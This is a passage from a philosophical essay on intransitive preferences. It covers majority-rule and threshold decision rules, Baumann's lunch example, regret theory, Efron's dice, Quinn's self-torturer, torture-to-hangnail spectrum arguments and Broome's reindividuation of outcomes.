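The lake apartment is larger than the garden one and has a better view. The brick-wall apartment is larger than the lake one and has a shorter commute. But the garden apartment has a better view and a shorter commute than the brick-wall one. If she always prefers the apartment that is better on two of the three criteria, her preferences form a cycle.

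The structure is the same as in Condorcet's paradox, where one majority of voters prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X, although each voter's own ranking is transitive. Here the criteria take the place of the voters. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) argues that the paradox can also arise for one person combining the attributes of risky options, and concludes that intransitive choices can be justified.

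I don't think the analogy with voting does much to justify a cycle, though. We count votes partly because we have no agreed way to compare how much voters care about the result. Someone choosing an apartment can ask herself whether 30 extra square metres are worth 55 more minutes of travel, but if she only counts criteria, she ignores the answer. The brick-wall apartment would still beat the lake one on commute if its journey took 59 minutes instead of 30. The count also depends on how she divides up the criteria. If she treated the morning and evening journeys as separate criteria, the lake apartment would tie with the garden one instead of beating it.

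Thoma herself defends her preferences by claiming that in each pair the advantages outweigh the disadvantage, not merely that they outnumber it. She therefore has to say how much each difference matters and whether all three judgements can be right together.

### Ignoring small differences

The candidate with the three university contracts could have arrived at her cycle by following a rule that Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls a lexicographic semiorder. She looks at pay first. If two contracts differ in pay by more than a threshold, say $700, she prefers the one that pays more. Otherwise she prefers the more prestigious one. Contracts A and B differ by $500, as do B and C, so she goes by prestige and prefers A to B and B to C. But A and C differ by $1,000, so she prefers C to A. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, describe the general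 rule, which is to go through the criteria in order and choose by the first one on which the options differ by more than the threshold.

Tversky explains why someone might use such a rule. An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. So he chooses the applicant with the higher score unless the difference is 3 points or less, in which case he chooses the more experienced one. If three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and the lower scorer always has more experience, he prefers 120 to 122, 122 to 124, and 124 to 120.

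Because the test is unreliable, a two-point lead deserves only a little weight, but it is still weak evidence of greater intelligence. Two such leads add up to a four-point lead, which he does take seriously. If he instead ranked applicants by an estimate of overall merit based on both scores and experience, his preferences would be transitive.

Tversky largely agrees. He regards the rule as an approximation to a person's "true preference", useful because weighing everything about a job offer or an applicant is hard work. Given that effort, he doubts that people who use the rule are necessarily irrational. They assume that nobody has arranged the options to exploit their method, as he did in his experiments. He also points out a problem that arises even without such manipulation. If the employer compares applicants two at a time and drops the loser, whom he hires depends on the order of the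 comparisons.

This is a good reason to use the rule, but it doesn't justify the cycle. Someone who rounds every price to the nearest dollar will treat three 40-cent purchases as free. Rounding may still be worth it for her, but she shouldn't conclude that she has spent nothing.

### When a difference counts for more than its parts

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, tries to justify a cycle without ignoring anything. Fred is choosing lunch. He can have a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. Paying $2 more hardly matters to him, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. Paying $4 more does matter, and he isn't so fond of saltimbocca, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann puts numbers on how much each difference counts:

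| Fred compares | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti with pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca with spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza with saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so he prefers the dish named first in each row. Here $4 counts 799 times as much as $2, but less extreme numbers also produce the cycle. With the same numbers for taste, it arises whenever $2 counts for less than 0.3 and $4 for more than 0.6.

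Tversky had already worked out when comparisons of this sort lead to cycles. In his additive difference model, a person takes the difference between two options on each criterion, applies a function that determines how much a difference of that size counts, and adds up the results. On any one criterion, the difference between pizza and spaghetti plus the difference between spaghetti and saltimbocca equals the difference between pizza and saltimbocca. If differences always count in proportion to their size, the totals add up in the same way, so a person who prefers pizza to spaghetti and spaghetti to saltimbocca must prefer pizza to saltimbocca. If differences count in some other way, the person can prefer saltimbocca to pizza, which completes a cycle.

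He proved that with three or more criteria, preferences of this kind are transitive if and only if all the functions are linear. With one criterion they are always transitive, because the option with the higher value is preferred however much the difference counts.

With two criteria, the functions need only have the same shape, up to a change of unit, for preferences to be transitive. Suppose Fred measured taste and money in comparable units and squared every difference, keeping its sign. The larger of two differences also has the larger square, so squaring would not change his preferences. To violate transitivity, Fred must therefore treat price differently from taste, as well as treating large differences in price as disproportionately important. This is consistent with Baumann's claim, which is only that such preferences *may* violate transitivity without irrationality.

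Diminishing marginal utility differs from the non-linearity Baumann describes. If Fred minds spending his sixth dollar more than his second because he has less left, each price still has its own disutility, and the differences between these disutilities add up. For Baumann, how much a *difference* counts is non-linear. A critic should resist this step, because the $4 difference between pizza and saltimbocca consists of two $2 differences, each of which Fred has counted as next to nothing.

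Baumann thinks we should presume that Fred is rational. He contrasts Fred with Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Nothing makes sense of Kurt's preferences, so the best explanation is that he is irrational. Fred's preferences form a cycle because he has more than one criterion and one of them is non-linear, and both features are ordinary in human choice. Baumann adds that Fred cannot do any better in his situation, so it is not true that he ought to.

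Explaining how a cycle arises does not yet justify it. Tversky describes a man who means to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each sum seems negligible next to the price. When the bill reaches $2,593, he finds that he would rather have the simplest car. It is at least as natural to say that he has learned he was underrating small sums as to say, with Baumann, that all his comparisons were correct. Fred could likewise decide that he was underrating his $2, and then he could do better after all. If Fred reconsiders and still thinks that $2 is trivial and $4 is not, Baumann's case is stronger, though Baumann would still need to explain why the whole should matter so much more than its parts.

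### Comparing gambles state by state

Regret is a possible account for choices under uncertainty. Someone who turns down a gamble that would have paid well may regret it, and a large regret may be more than twice as bad as one half its size. In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, proposed theories of choice that include this effect. In regret theory, a person compares what two options would give her in each state of the world, and gives disproportionately more weight to large differences.

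Consider three gambles whose payments depend on which of three equally likely states obtains:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| C | $20 | $0 | $10 |

Suppose she scores each difference by squaring it and keeping its sign, so that getting $10 less counts as −100 and getting $20 more counts as +400. Comparing A with B gives −100 in state 1, −100 in state 2 and +400 in state 3. The total is +200, so she prefers A to B. The same calculation gives +200 for B against C and for C against A, so her preferences form a cycle.

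If she instead prefers whichever gamble is more likely to pay more, she is again using majority rule, with states in place of voters, and the cycle runs the other way. B pays more than A in two of the three states, C pays more than B in two, and A pays more than C in two.

Both cycles look odd because A, B and C are equal as prospects. Each gives a one in three chance of $0, of $10 and of $20. They differ only in which state goes with which payment, and she has no interest in the states themselves. Yet someone who uses signed squares would pay $2 to have A instead of B. (The differences are then −12, −12 and +18, and their signed squares add up to +36.) Someone who goes by the more likely winner would pay $9 to have B instead of A, since B would still pay more in two states. Each of them pays for a gamble with exactly the same chances as one she could have had for free, so a single trade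 is enough to show that something is wrong.

A defender of regret theory can reply that the gambles differ for someone who minds missing out. If she holds B and state 3 obtains, she gets nothing when A would have paid $20. This reply is plausible if regret is a feeling, but then the feeling is part of what she gets, and "$0, having turned down $20" is a different outcome from "$0, having turned down $10". The B that she compares with A is then not quite the same option as the B that she compares with C, so the three preferences need not form a cycle. To keep the cycle, the defender must say that differences count disproportionately even if she feels no regret, perhaps because she will never learn which state obtained. It is then hard to see why she should pay $2 for the same chances.

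Baumann discusses a similar problem for his own view, one that Peter Fishburn raised in 1991. Suppose one ticket gives Fred saltimbocca, spaghetti or pizza, depending on which of three equally likely states obtains, and another gives him spaghetti, pizza or saltimbocca in those same states. He prefers what the first ticket gives him in every state, though both offer the same lunches with the same chances. The dominance principle that Gustafsson used to extend the money pump implies that Fred should prefer the first ticket. Baumann finds this implausible and concludes that the principle needs modifying once we give up transitivity, but he does not say how. Modifying it might also block Gustafsson's extension, but this has a serious drawback, because Fred would have to regard the tickets as equal while knowing that, whatever happens, he will prefer what the first one gives him.

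Under Fishburn's own theory, a person would not pay to swap one prospect for another that gives the same chances of the same outcomes. The theory uses a skew-symmetric function φ(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers outcome x to outcome y and changes sign when x and y are swapped. To compare prospects p and q, one takes each pair of outcomes, x from p and y from q, multiplies φ(x, y) by the probabilities that p yields x and that q yields y, and adds up the results. The person prefers p if the sum is positive. If φ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), this is expected utility theory.

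Fishburn's comparison uses only the probabilities of outcomes, not the states in which they occur. It therefore ranks A, B and C equally, because for every pair of outcomes that favours A over B, an equally likely pair favours B over A by the same amount. But the theory still permits cycles among prospects with different probabilities, so the objection about equal prospects does not rule out every cycle.

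### Is preference essentially comparative?

A critic of these rules will say that the person should evaluate each option as a whole and then compare the results, which guarantees transitivity. Baumann replies that nobody can evaluate an option this way, because an option has no desirability by itself. To want something is to prefer having it to not having it, so preference is more basic than desire. He also thinks that a person can tell which of three options is best only by comparing them in pairs. Larry Temkin also defends a comparative view, on which the relevant criteria can change from one pair to the next. Baumann does not rely on such changes, since cycles would be unsurprising if a person kept changing her criteria.

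Baumann may well be right that all evaluation is comparative, but this does not justify cycles. Expected utility theory also derives utilities from preferences between options, and it requires those preferences to be transitive. Even if we could find out which of two sticks is longer only by laying them side by side, "longer than" would still be transitive. A defender of cycles needs the stronger claim that how X compares with Y and how Y compares with Z do not always settle how X compares with Z.

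*What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit 2024) discusses Paul Anand's illustration of how this could be so. The best team in a league may regularly lose to a much weaker one that has the right players to beat it. Anand set this against Davidson's comparison of preference with length. Veit thinks that both are only metaphors and that neither shows what preference must be like. He argues that there is no single true theory of rationality, and that transitivity is an idealisation that suits some models and not others. That may be good advice for an economist building models, but it doesn't help Fred decide whether to revise his preferences.

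The result of a match depends on how the teams affect each other on the field, but Fred's lunches don't affect each other, and he will eat only one of them. So a defender of his cycle has to explain what in a comparison between two lunches corresponds to the match. For gambles, regret could fill that role, but it brings the difficulties already described.

Baumann himself limits how independent the comparisons can be. He calls an option good if it is better than a neutral one and bad if it is worse, and he accepts that a good option is always better than a bad one. He therefore allows cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. This is sensible, since otherwise a person might rationally prefer something bad to something good. But then comparing two options with a neutral one can settle how they compare with each other, which raises the question of why another option, such as a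 plate of spaghetti, cannot do the same.

Baumann first replies to the money pump with the same appeal to foresight that Schick made, which does not work against the Upfront Money Pump. He also replies that if Fred's preferences are acceptable on independent grounds, even a successful money pump would show only that his irrationality is blameless and inevitable. Baumann's defense therefore depends on whether Fred is right that two negligible sums make a considerable one.

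### Intransitive dice

There are relations that look like "better than" and do run in a circle. The statistician Bradley Efron designed a set of four dice, described by Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, in which each die beats the next two times out of three:

| Die | Faces | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | Threes |
| Threes | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Sixes |
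| Sixes | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | Fives |
| Fives | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | Fours |

If the higher roll wins a prize, a sensible player lets her opponent choose a die first and then takes the one that beats it. Poddiakov concludes that transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality, and that choosing transitively among such dice is a mistake. He cites a teacher, George Howard, whose students bet their own money assuming that one of the dice must be the best.

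The students did make a mistake, but the player who avoids it does not have cyclic preferences. She is choosing between bets rather than dice. The fours give her a two in three chance of the prize against the threes, but only one in three against the fives. She always prefers the better chance. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit made much the same point in 1988, when they argued that her choices among dice form a cycle *because* her preferences over money are transitive. This also explains Poddiakov's observation that such a player can profit by repeatedly paying to swap dice. Each time she buys a better chance of winning, whereas the candidate who pays the dean ends up with the contract she started with.

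Edward's example of a princess, which illustrates what Bar-Hillel and Margalit call external cyclicity, is less straightforward. She must choose between two of three princes and decides to marry whichever would win a boxing match. Prince A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A. Edward says that her preferences are rational, granting her criterion. But unlike the dice player, she wins no prize if her prince would win. She may care that her husband could beat the man she turned down. Then marrying A instead of B is a different outcome from marrying A instead of C. Or she may just be using the boxing records to make up her mind, as she might use a coin, and then we can learn little from her choices about which prince she prefers.

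To get a real cycle of preferences, we can remove the opponent and let each die pay the number it rolls in dollars. Each die is then a gamble, and someone who, of any two dice, prefers the one more likely to pay more has cyclic preferences. Her rule is a case of Fishburn's theory, with φ equal to 1 for any gain and −1 for any loss. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) tested whether people's preferences would cycle over lotteries designed around a related paradox. They report that some people's did, though Michael Birnbaum has questioned their statistical methods.

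The relation "more likely to yield the higher number" is provably not transitive. That doesn't mean we should base our preferences on it, and when there is no opponent we have little reason to. Someone who does so prefers the threes to the sixes and gives up 33 cents on average. In exchange she gets a two in three chance of receiving more than the other die would have paid, but she gets no extra reward when that happens.

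## Can a series of reasonable small steps justify a cycle?

Baumann's Fred treats each of two extra $2 payments as trivial but a $4 payment as considerable, so a critic can fairly say that he underrates $2. That criticism is harder to make when a cycle has hundreds of steps, each too small to notice, and leads from comfort to agony. Warren Quinn devised such a case about one man's preferences, and Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin devised similar cases about which outcomes are better.

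### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its 1,001 settings run from 0, which is painless, to 1,000. The current rises so little from one setting to the next that he can't feel the difference, but he can tell distant settings apart, and the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he can try out all the settings. He must then go back to the one he was at and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

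After 1,000 moves he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be rid of the pain. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, who raise the payment to $100,000, trace the puzzle to these claims:

1. If he faced any one of these choices on its own, he would take the money and move up.
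2. At some setting he would pay back everything he had earned, and more, to return to 0.
3. These preferences are not irrational, whether we consider them singly or together.

Claims 1 and 2 only describe a possible person, so a defender of transitivity has to deny claim 3. The defender should explain what is wrong with this person's attitudes, not just point out that the preferences form a cycle, because the attitudes are ordinary. Most people would take a large sum for a pain they couldn't notice, and most would refuse any sum for lifelong agony.

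Foresight can keep the man out of agony. Suppose a refusal ends the series and he reasons by backward induction. He then leaves 0 only if he prefers the setting where he expects to stop, with the money he would have there, to staying at 0. So he never ends up at a setting where he would pay to return to 0.

But he is still vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump. Someone first offers to leave him at setting 0 for $20. If he refuses, they offer him setting 1,000 with $10 million, then setting 999 with $10,000 less, and so on down to setting 1 with $10,000. The offers end when he accepts one, and if he refuses them all, he stays at 0 for free. He would accept setting 1 rather than stay at 0, and setting 2 rather than end up at 1, and so on up to setting 1,000. Refusing to pay would therefore lead him to accept setting 1,000, so he pays the $20.

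### Do the small differences add up?

The simplest reply to the puzzle is to average over the moves. Going from 0 to 1,000 makes him worse off, even with $10 million. If that change is just the sum of 1,000 moves, the moves make him worse off on average, so at least one of them must leave him worse off despite the $10,000. The early moves may still be worth making, since his first $10,000 probably helps him more than his last.

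This reply assumes that the value of the whole change is the sum of the values of the steps. A defender of the cycle denies this, but then has to explain where the agony comes from, if not from the steps.

Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain how a step the self-torturer can't feel could make him worse off. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that such differences show up indirectly. In their version, as Tenenbaum and Raffman present it, he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each with phrases such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He describes the lowest and highest settings very differently, so how often he uses each description must change between some adjacent settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This is evidence that the higher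 setting hurts more on average. Since he cares about pain, he should weigh that difference against the money, and eventually the money will not be enough to make up for the added pain.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels right now, which does not depend on how he would describe the settings at other times. This is not very convincing, because he will wear the device for a long time, and those other times are part of what he is choosing.

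Their example of a smoker is better. Each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation. The smoker prefers smoking the next cigarette to not smoking it, but she thinks no amount of smoking is worth the cancer that continuing would almost certainly cause. Because no hidden damage builds up, she faces the same trade-off every time. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that expected utility theory allows her only to smoke always or never, whereas it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and quit.

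If each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, smoking 200,000 of them brings the risk to about 86%. The early cigarettes add more to this total than the late ones, because a late one matters only if none of the earlier ones has already caused the disease. The first adds about seven times as much as the last. So if every cigarette is equally enjoyable, their pleasures simply add up, and all 200,000 together are not worth the risk, then the first is not worth the risk it adds either. Someone who thinks that a few are fine can drop the assumption of equal enjoyment, which is not very realistic anyway.

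The puzzle also arises when each step is noticeable, since $100,000 still seems a good price for a slight but noticeable increase in pain. Arntzenius and McCarthy reply that the man values money less as he gets richer, so at some point another $100,000 will not be worth even a slight increase. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he might reach unbearable pain before then, especially if the payments grow. But if the value of the whole series is the sum of the values of its steps, at least one step must have been a bad bargain by the time he would give back all the money to return to 0.

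The implication for single choices is harder to accept. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain about as bad as the self-torturer's pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Trustworthy experimenters offer Barry $100,000 to take one injection, which will make his pain worse by an amount he can't notice. No other offers will follow. If the self-torturer ought to refuse to move up because that step is not worth the money, then Barry ought to refuse too, yet it seems obvious that he should accept. But this intuition relies on the idea that an unnoticeable difference can't matter much, which the argument from frequencies puts in doubt.

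### From torture to a hangnail

In Rachels's and Temkin's examples, each step makes a noticeable difference, and their argument is about which outcomes are better rather than which ones anyone prefers. Rachels (1998) compares one year of excruciating agony with 100 years of slightly milder pain, then with 10,000 years of still milder pain, and so on down to 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the pain lasts a hundred times as long and is only slightly milder. But the last outcome seems better than the first. Temkin's similar example from 1996 starts with two years of torture and ends with a hangnail that lasts thousands of years.

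This is a spectrum argument. Its premises are:

1. Spectrum: a finite series of pains leads from torture to a hangnail, each only slightly milder than the one before.
2. Trade-off: however long a pain lasts, a slightly milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough.
3. Hangnail: no period of hangnail pain, however long, is worse than two years of torture.

The spectrum and trade-off premises let us start from two years of torture and move repeatedly to something worse until we reach an enormously long hangnail. If betterness is transitive, this hangnail is worse than the torture, which contradicts the hangnail premise. Temkin applies similar reasoning to numbers of people. A review of his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* illustrates the trade-off with cancer patients. Curing a large enough group seems better than curing a smaller group whose cancer is slightly more serious.

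Rachels and Temkin took for granted that the series is finite. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* that Rachels and Temkin's assumptions do not guarantee this. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because he must first cover an endless series of shrinking distances. The reductions in pain could likewise shrink so fast that the series never reaches the pain of a hangnail.

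A simple scoring rule shows how this could happen. The rule multiplies a pain's duration by the amount its intensity exceeds a hangnail's, and a higher score means a worse pain. Reducing that excess by a tenth and doubling the duration makes the score 1.8 times as high, so the milder, longer pain is worse. We can repeat this step forever without reaching a hangnail, which scores zero however long it lasts. The ranking is transitive because it orders pains by their numerical scores.

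In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson replies that this flaw is easy to repair by requiring every reduction to be the same size. This seems no less plausible, and people can't distinguish infinitely many levels of pain. Equal reductions eventually take us from a pain just above a hangnail to a hangnail or something milder. At that step, the scoring rule implies that the milder pain could not be worse than the stronger one, however long it lasted. More generally, anyone who accepts the spectrum and hangnail premises and wants to keep transitivity must accept a sharp drop of this kind somewhere.

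### Can we avoid the sharp drop?

Theron Pummer argues that a sharp drop is hard to accept because it implies either that extra time in pain almost stops mattering beyond some point, or that a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. But he also argues that giving up transitivity does not avoid the problem.

To see why, compare every pain with the same two years of torture. Three years of torture is worse than two. Suppose that if some period of one pain is worse than those two years, so is some period of a slightly milder pain. Then, going down the spectrum step by step, we reach some period of hangnail pain that is worse than the torture. This contradicts the hangnail premise without using transitivity. So anyone who accepts the spectrum and hangnail premises must say that at some point on the spectrum a long enough pain could be worse than the torture, but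 a slightly milder one could not, however long it lasted.

An opponent of transitivity could accept this and keep the trade-off premise for neighbouring pains. But if extra length can make up for a slight difference in intensity when we compare two pains, it is hard to see why it can't also do so when we compare each of them with the torture. This greatly weakens the case against transitivity, because one of the main reasons to give up transitivity was to avoid a sharp drop.

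Pummer's version has the form of a sorites, the paradox in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so he isn't bald even with hardly any left. Thomas (2021), in *Are spectrum arguments defused by vagueness?*, argues that some spectrum arguments arise from vagueness even though they differ formally from a sorites. On one familiar account of vagueness, it would be true that the trade-off fails at some step, but not definitely true of any particular step that it fails there. That would explain why every step looks acceptable.

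Judging by similarity, which Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006) discuss in *Transitivity, the Sorites paradox, and similarity-based decision-making*, could also make each step look acceptable. Two neighbouring pains differ only slightly in intensity but greatly in length, so a person who ignores the small difference will judge by length alone. When she compares torture with a hangnail, the difference in intensity is too large to ignore. Tversky's employer made the same mistake when he ignored small differences in test scores.

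Alternatively, some neighbouring pains may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This blocks the chain without implying that the milder pain is better. In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) accept that this works formally, but they think it has a significant drawback. Ordinarily, two incomparable options can remain incomparable when one is made slightly worse. Here there would have to be what they call radical incommensurability, in which the milder pain remains incomparable with its neighbour however long it lasts, even a billion times as long.

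Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, raises a further problem for opponents of transitivity by adding pleasure to the spectrum. He starts with a life containing one year of agony and three years of ecstasy, which he supposes is enough ecstasy to make the life neither good nor bad overall. At each step, the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long, while the ecstasy stays the same.

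| Life | Pain | Ecstasy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year of agony | 3 years |
| B | 2 years, slightly milder | 3 years |
| D | 8 years, milder again | 3 years |
| Z | About 33.6 million years of very mild pain | 3 years |

Life D is surely bad. If each life is worse than the one before it, and whatever is worse than something bad is also bad, then every later life is bad, including Z. But if A is worse than Z, as the usual judgement about torture and hangnails suggests, then A must be bad too, although Nebel chose its ecstasy to make it neutral. This argument does not assume transitivity either. Baumann wanted to allow cycles only among options that are all good or all bad, but in another of Nebel's spectra, pleasure and pain vary together and the small steps lead to an apparent cycle that includes both good and bad lives.

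Cycles also cause trouble when several people are involved. Suppose one person occupies each position in a cycle, and everyone moves to the neighbouring position where they would be better off. Everyone gains, but the group occupies the same positions as before. If it doesn't matter who is in which position, the new arrangement can't be better overall. Fred faced the same difficulty with Fishburn's lottery tickets, with states of the world instead of people.

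### Do different comparisons call for different factors?

Temkin defends an essentially comparative view of goodness, on which the value of an outcome depends on the alternative we compare it with. Both intensity and length matter when we compare torture with a slightly milder pain, but when we compare torture with a hangnail, the difference in intensity outweighs any difference in length. Rachels makes the related claim that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind.

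The rival view is that an outcome's value depends only on features of the outcome itself. If each outcome has a fixed amount of value in this sense, "better than" is transitive, because "more than" is. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, accepts that "better than" is asymmetric on both views, meaning that if A is better than B, B is not better than A. So he need not contradict himself about any single pair.

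In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield denies Temkin's claim that the comparative view threatens transitivity. The value of a fine meal might depend partly on which other meals were available. The meal can then have different values on different menus, while the meals on each menu still form a transitive ranking. If we take one comparison from each of three menus, they may appear to form a cycle, but no single ranking need contain that cycle.

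Temkin could reply that he means all his comparisons to hold together. He would then have to say at what point a milder pain can no longer be worse than torture, however long it lasts. If we compare torture with each milder pain in turn, we will reach such a point. The comparative view can explain why torture and a hangnail call for different treatment, but it doesn't remove the sharp drop from a pain that could be worse than torture if it lasted long enough to a slightly milder one that could not.

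### Could betterness be transitive when preference is not?

John Broome holds that transitivity is a logical truth about comparatives. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall", and no comparative can form a cycle. Temkin replied in 2012 that "better than" may have a sense that is transitive in this way, but that it can also refer to an important normative relation that need not be transitive. Nebel thinks that Temkin and his allies then need to explain what they mean by the term. The premises of the spectrum argument are claims that one pain is worse than another, and we shouldn't accept them if we don't know what "worse" means.

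Broome's claim seems right about the ordinary meaning of "better". If so, the trade-off premise and the hangnail premise can't both be true, given the spectrum. But we would still not know which to reject, and we would have learned little about whether the self-torturer's preferences are rational.

Chrisoula Andreou argued in 2019 for keeping the presumption that "better than" is acyclic even if some cyclic preferences turn out to be rational. On her view, the self-torturer might rationally prefer each setting to the one below it and also prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000, although in at least one of these comparisons the preferred setting would not be better.

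Andreou thinks that betterness would then have more to do with choice, not less. This makes sense, because a person with cyclic preferences may prefer another option to whichever one she chooses. But if betterness is acyclic, any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option is better than.

### Living with the self-torturer's preferences

If the man's preferences are rational, he still needs to know when to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare him with someone writing a book. At any point, she could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, so no particular moment of writing is necessary. But if she reads whenever she would rather read than write, she will never write the book. Buying milk on the way home is different, because someone who has passed six of the seven shops has to stop at the last one.

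They call this a vague project. She must write often enough over the whole period, and she may write at particular moments even when she would prefer to read. The self-torturer's vague projects are to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain. He must stop at a setting that is acceptable on both counts, but he may choose among many. No single move up has to be a mistake, even though moving up every time would be irrational. Barry faces only one choice, so his wish for a life without much pain gives him no similar permission to refuse, and he should take the $100,000.

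This fits how we react to another of their examples, in which a man forgets each earlier move, thinks that his pain comes from an accident, and expects no further offers. He may end up in agony without doing anything irrational from his own point of view. The original self-torturer can't be excused in this way, because he remembers his earlier moves, knows what causes his pain, and expects further offers.

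Michael Bratman proposed instead that the man should plan to stop at some setting and keep to his plan, much as a resolute chooser would. If he abandons the plan, he can expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person might plan to stop at 25 but go on to 26 and stop there. He gets more money and can't feel any difference in pain, so it is hard to see what he has done wrong. White (2017) regards both approaches as incomplete. Portmore argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that even if moving up always satisfies the man's preferences best, it does not follow that he always ought to move up.

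Tenenbaum and Raffman's account could also help against the Upfront Money Pump. If the self-torturer may turn down setting 1,000 and wait for an acceptable setting further down the series, he need not pay the $20. But suppose he has reached Barry's level of pain and has only one offer left. He and Barry can reach the same outcomes, yet it seems only the self-torturer may refuse. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, so Tenenbaum and Raffman need some reason to think that being partway through a series matters.

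Their account also works only if the man's interest in avoiding pain is a vague project. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), argues that this interest is graded rather than vague. If less pain is always at least slightly better, every move has some drawback, and he can ask whether $10,000 makes up for it. In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that their account gives no reason to revise standard decision theory if vague projects merely give rise to sorites paradoxes. He thinks their argument fails for most vague projects, including the self-torturer's.

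Andreou suggests that he sort outcomes into categories as well as compare them in pairs. For example, staying at 0 with no money might be acceptable, a low setting with a few hundred thousand dollars might be excellent, and setting 1,000 would be terrible whatever it paid. Unlike his preferences between settings, these categories do not form a cycle. Given these categories, he should not end up with a terrible outcome when he could have had an acceptable one, or an acceptable outcome when he could have had an excellent one.

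The boundaries between the categories may be vague, but he does not have to find the last excellent setting. He can stop at one that is clearly excellent, even though he would prefer the next setting if he compared only those two. This is sensible advice whether or not his preferences are rational. But if setting 30 is excellent and setting 900 is terrible, a critic can still argue that some of the 870 moves between them must have harmed him more than the $10,000 benefited him.

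## When does a change of context explain an apparent inconsistency?

Each of the self-torturer's settings feels the same whatever he compares it with. In other apparent cycles, an option changes with its alternatives, so a person who seems to rank one option inconsistently may really be ranking two different options. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone to the mountains. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

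These preferences form a cycle if "home" is a single outcome. Suppose we divide it into staying at home without being a coward, which Maurice can have when the alternative is Rome, and staying at home as a coward, which is what he gets when the alternative is mountaineering. He then has an ordinary ranking:

1. Home, without being a coward
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, as a coward

Philosophers call this move reindividuation. It works whenever someone cares about several things and one of them matters only in some comparisons.

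### The danger of unlimited redescription

Herb, another of Filipović's examples, wants to buy shares in a car company only for a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb can split an option in two, as Maurice does, and rank "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" last.

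Anyone with cyclic preferences can remove the cycle by counting an option as a different outcome when the context changes. If every such distinction is legitimate, no set of choices can violate transitivity.

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses this problem against a view inspired by David Hume. A moderate Humean thinks that no preference is irrational by itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger, but that some combinations of preferences are irrational. According to the reconstruction in Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), the moderate Humean can stop Herb only by forbidding him to divide Fiat in two or by requiring him to be indifferent between the two Fiats. Either way, she has to say that a particular preference is irrational by itself, which contradicts her view.

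### What may count as a difference?

Broome's own proposal is to count two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could rationally support a preference, and otherwise to count them as one. On Filipović's reading, this allows Maurice to divide "home", provided that staying there really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes staying at home worse. (Mamou takes the principle to merge Maurice's two outcomes, but that would follow only if it were irrational to mind being a coward.)

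It is not always clear which differences pass. Suppose that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant sense without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally care about it. He also asks why Herb's hatred shouldn't count if silliness does.

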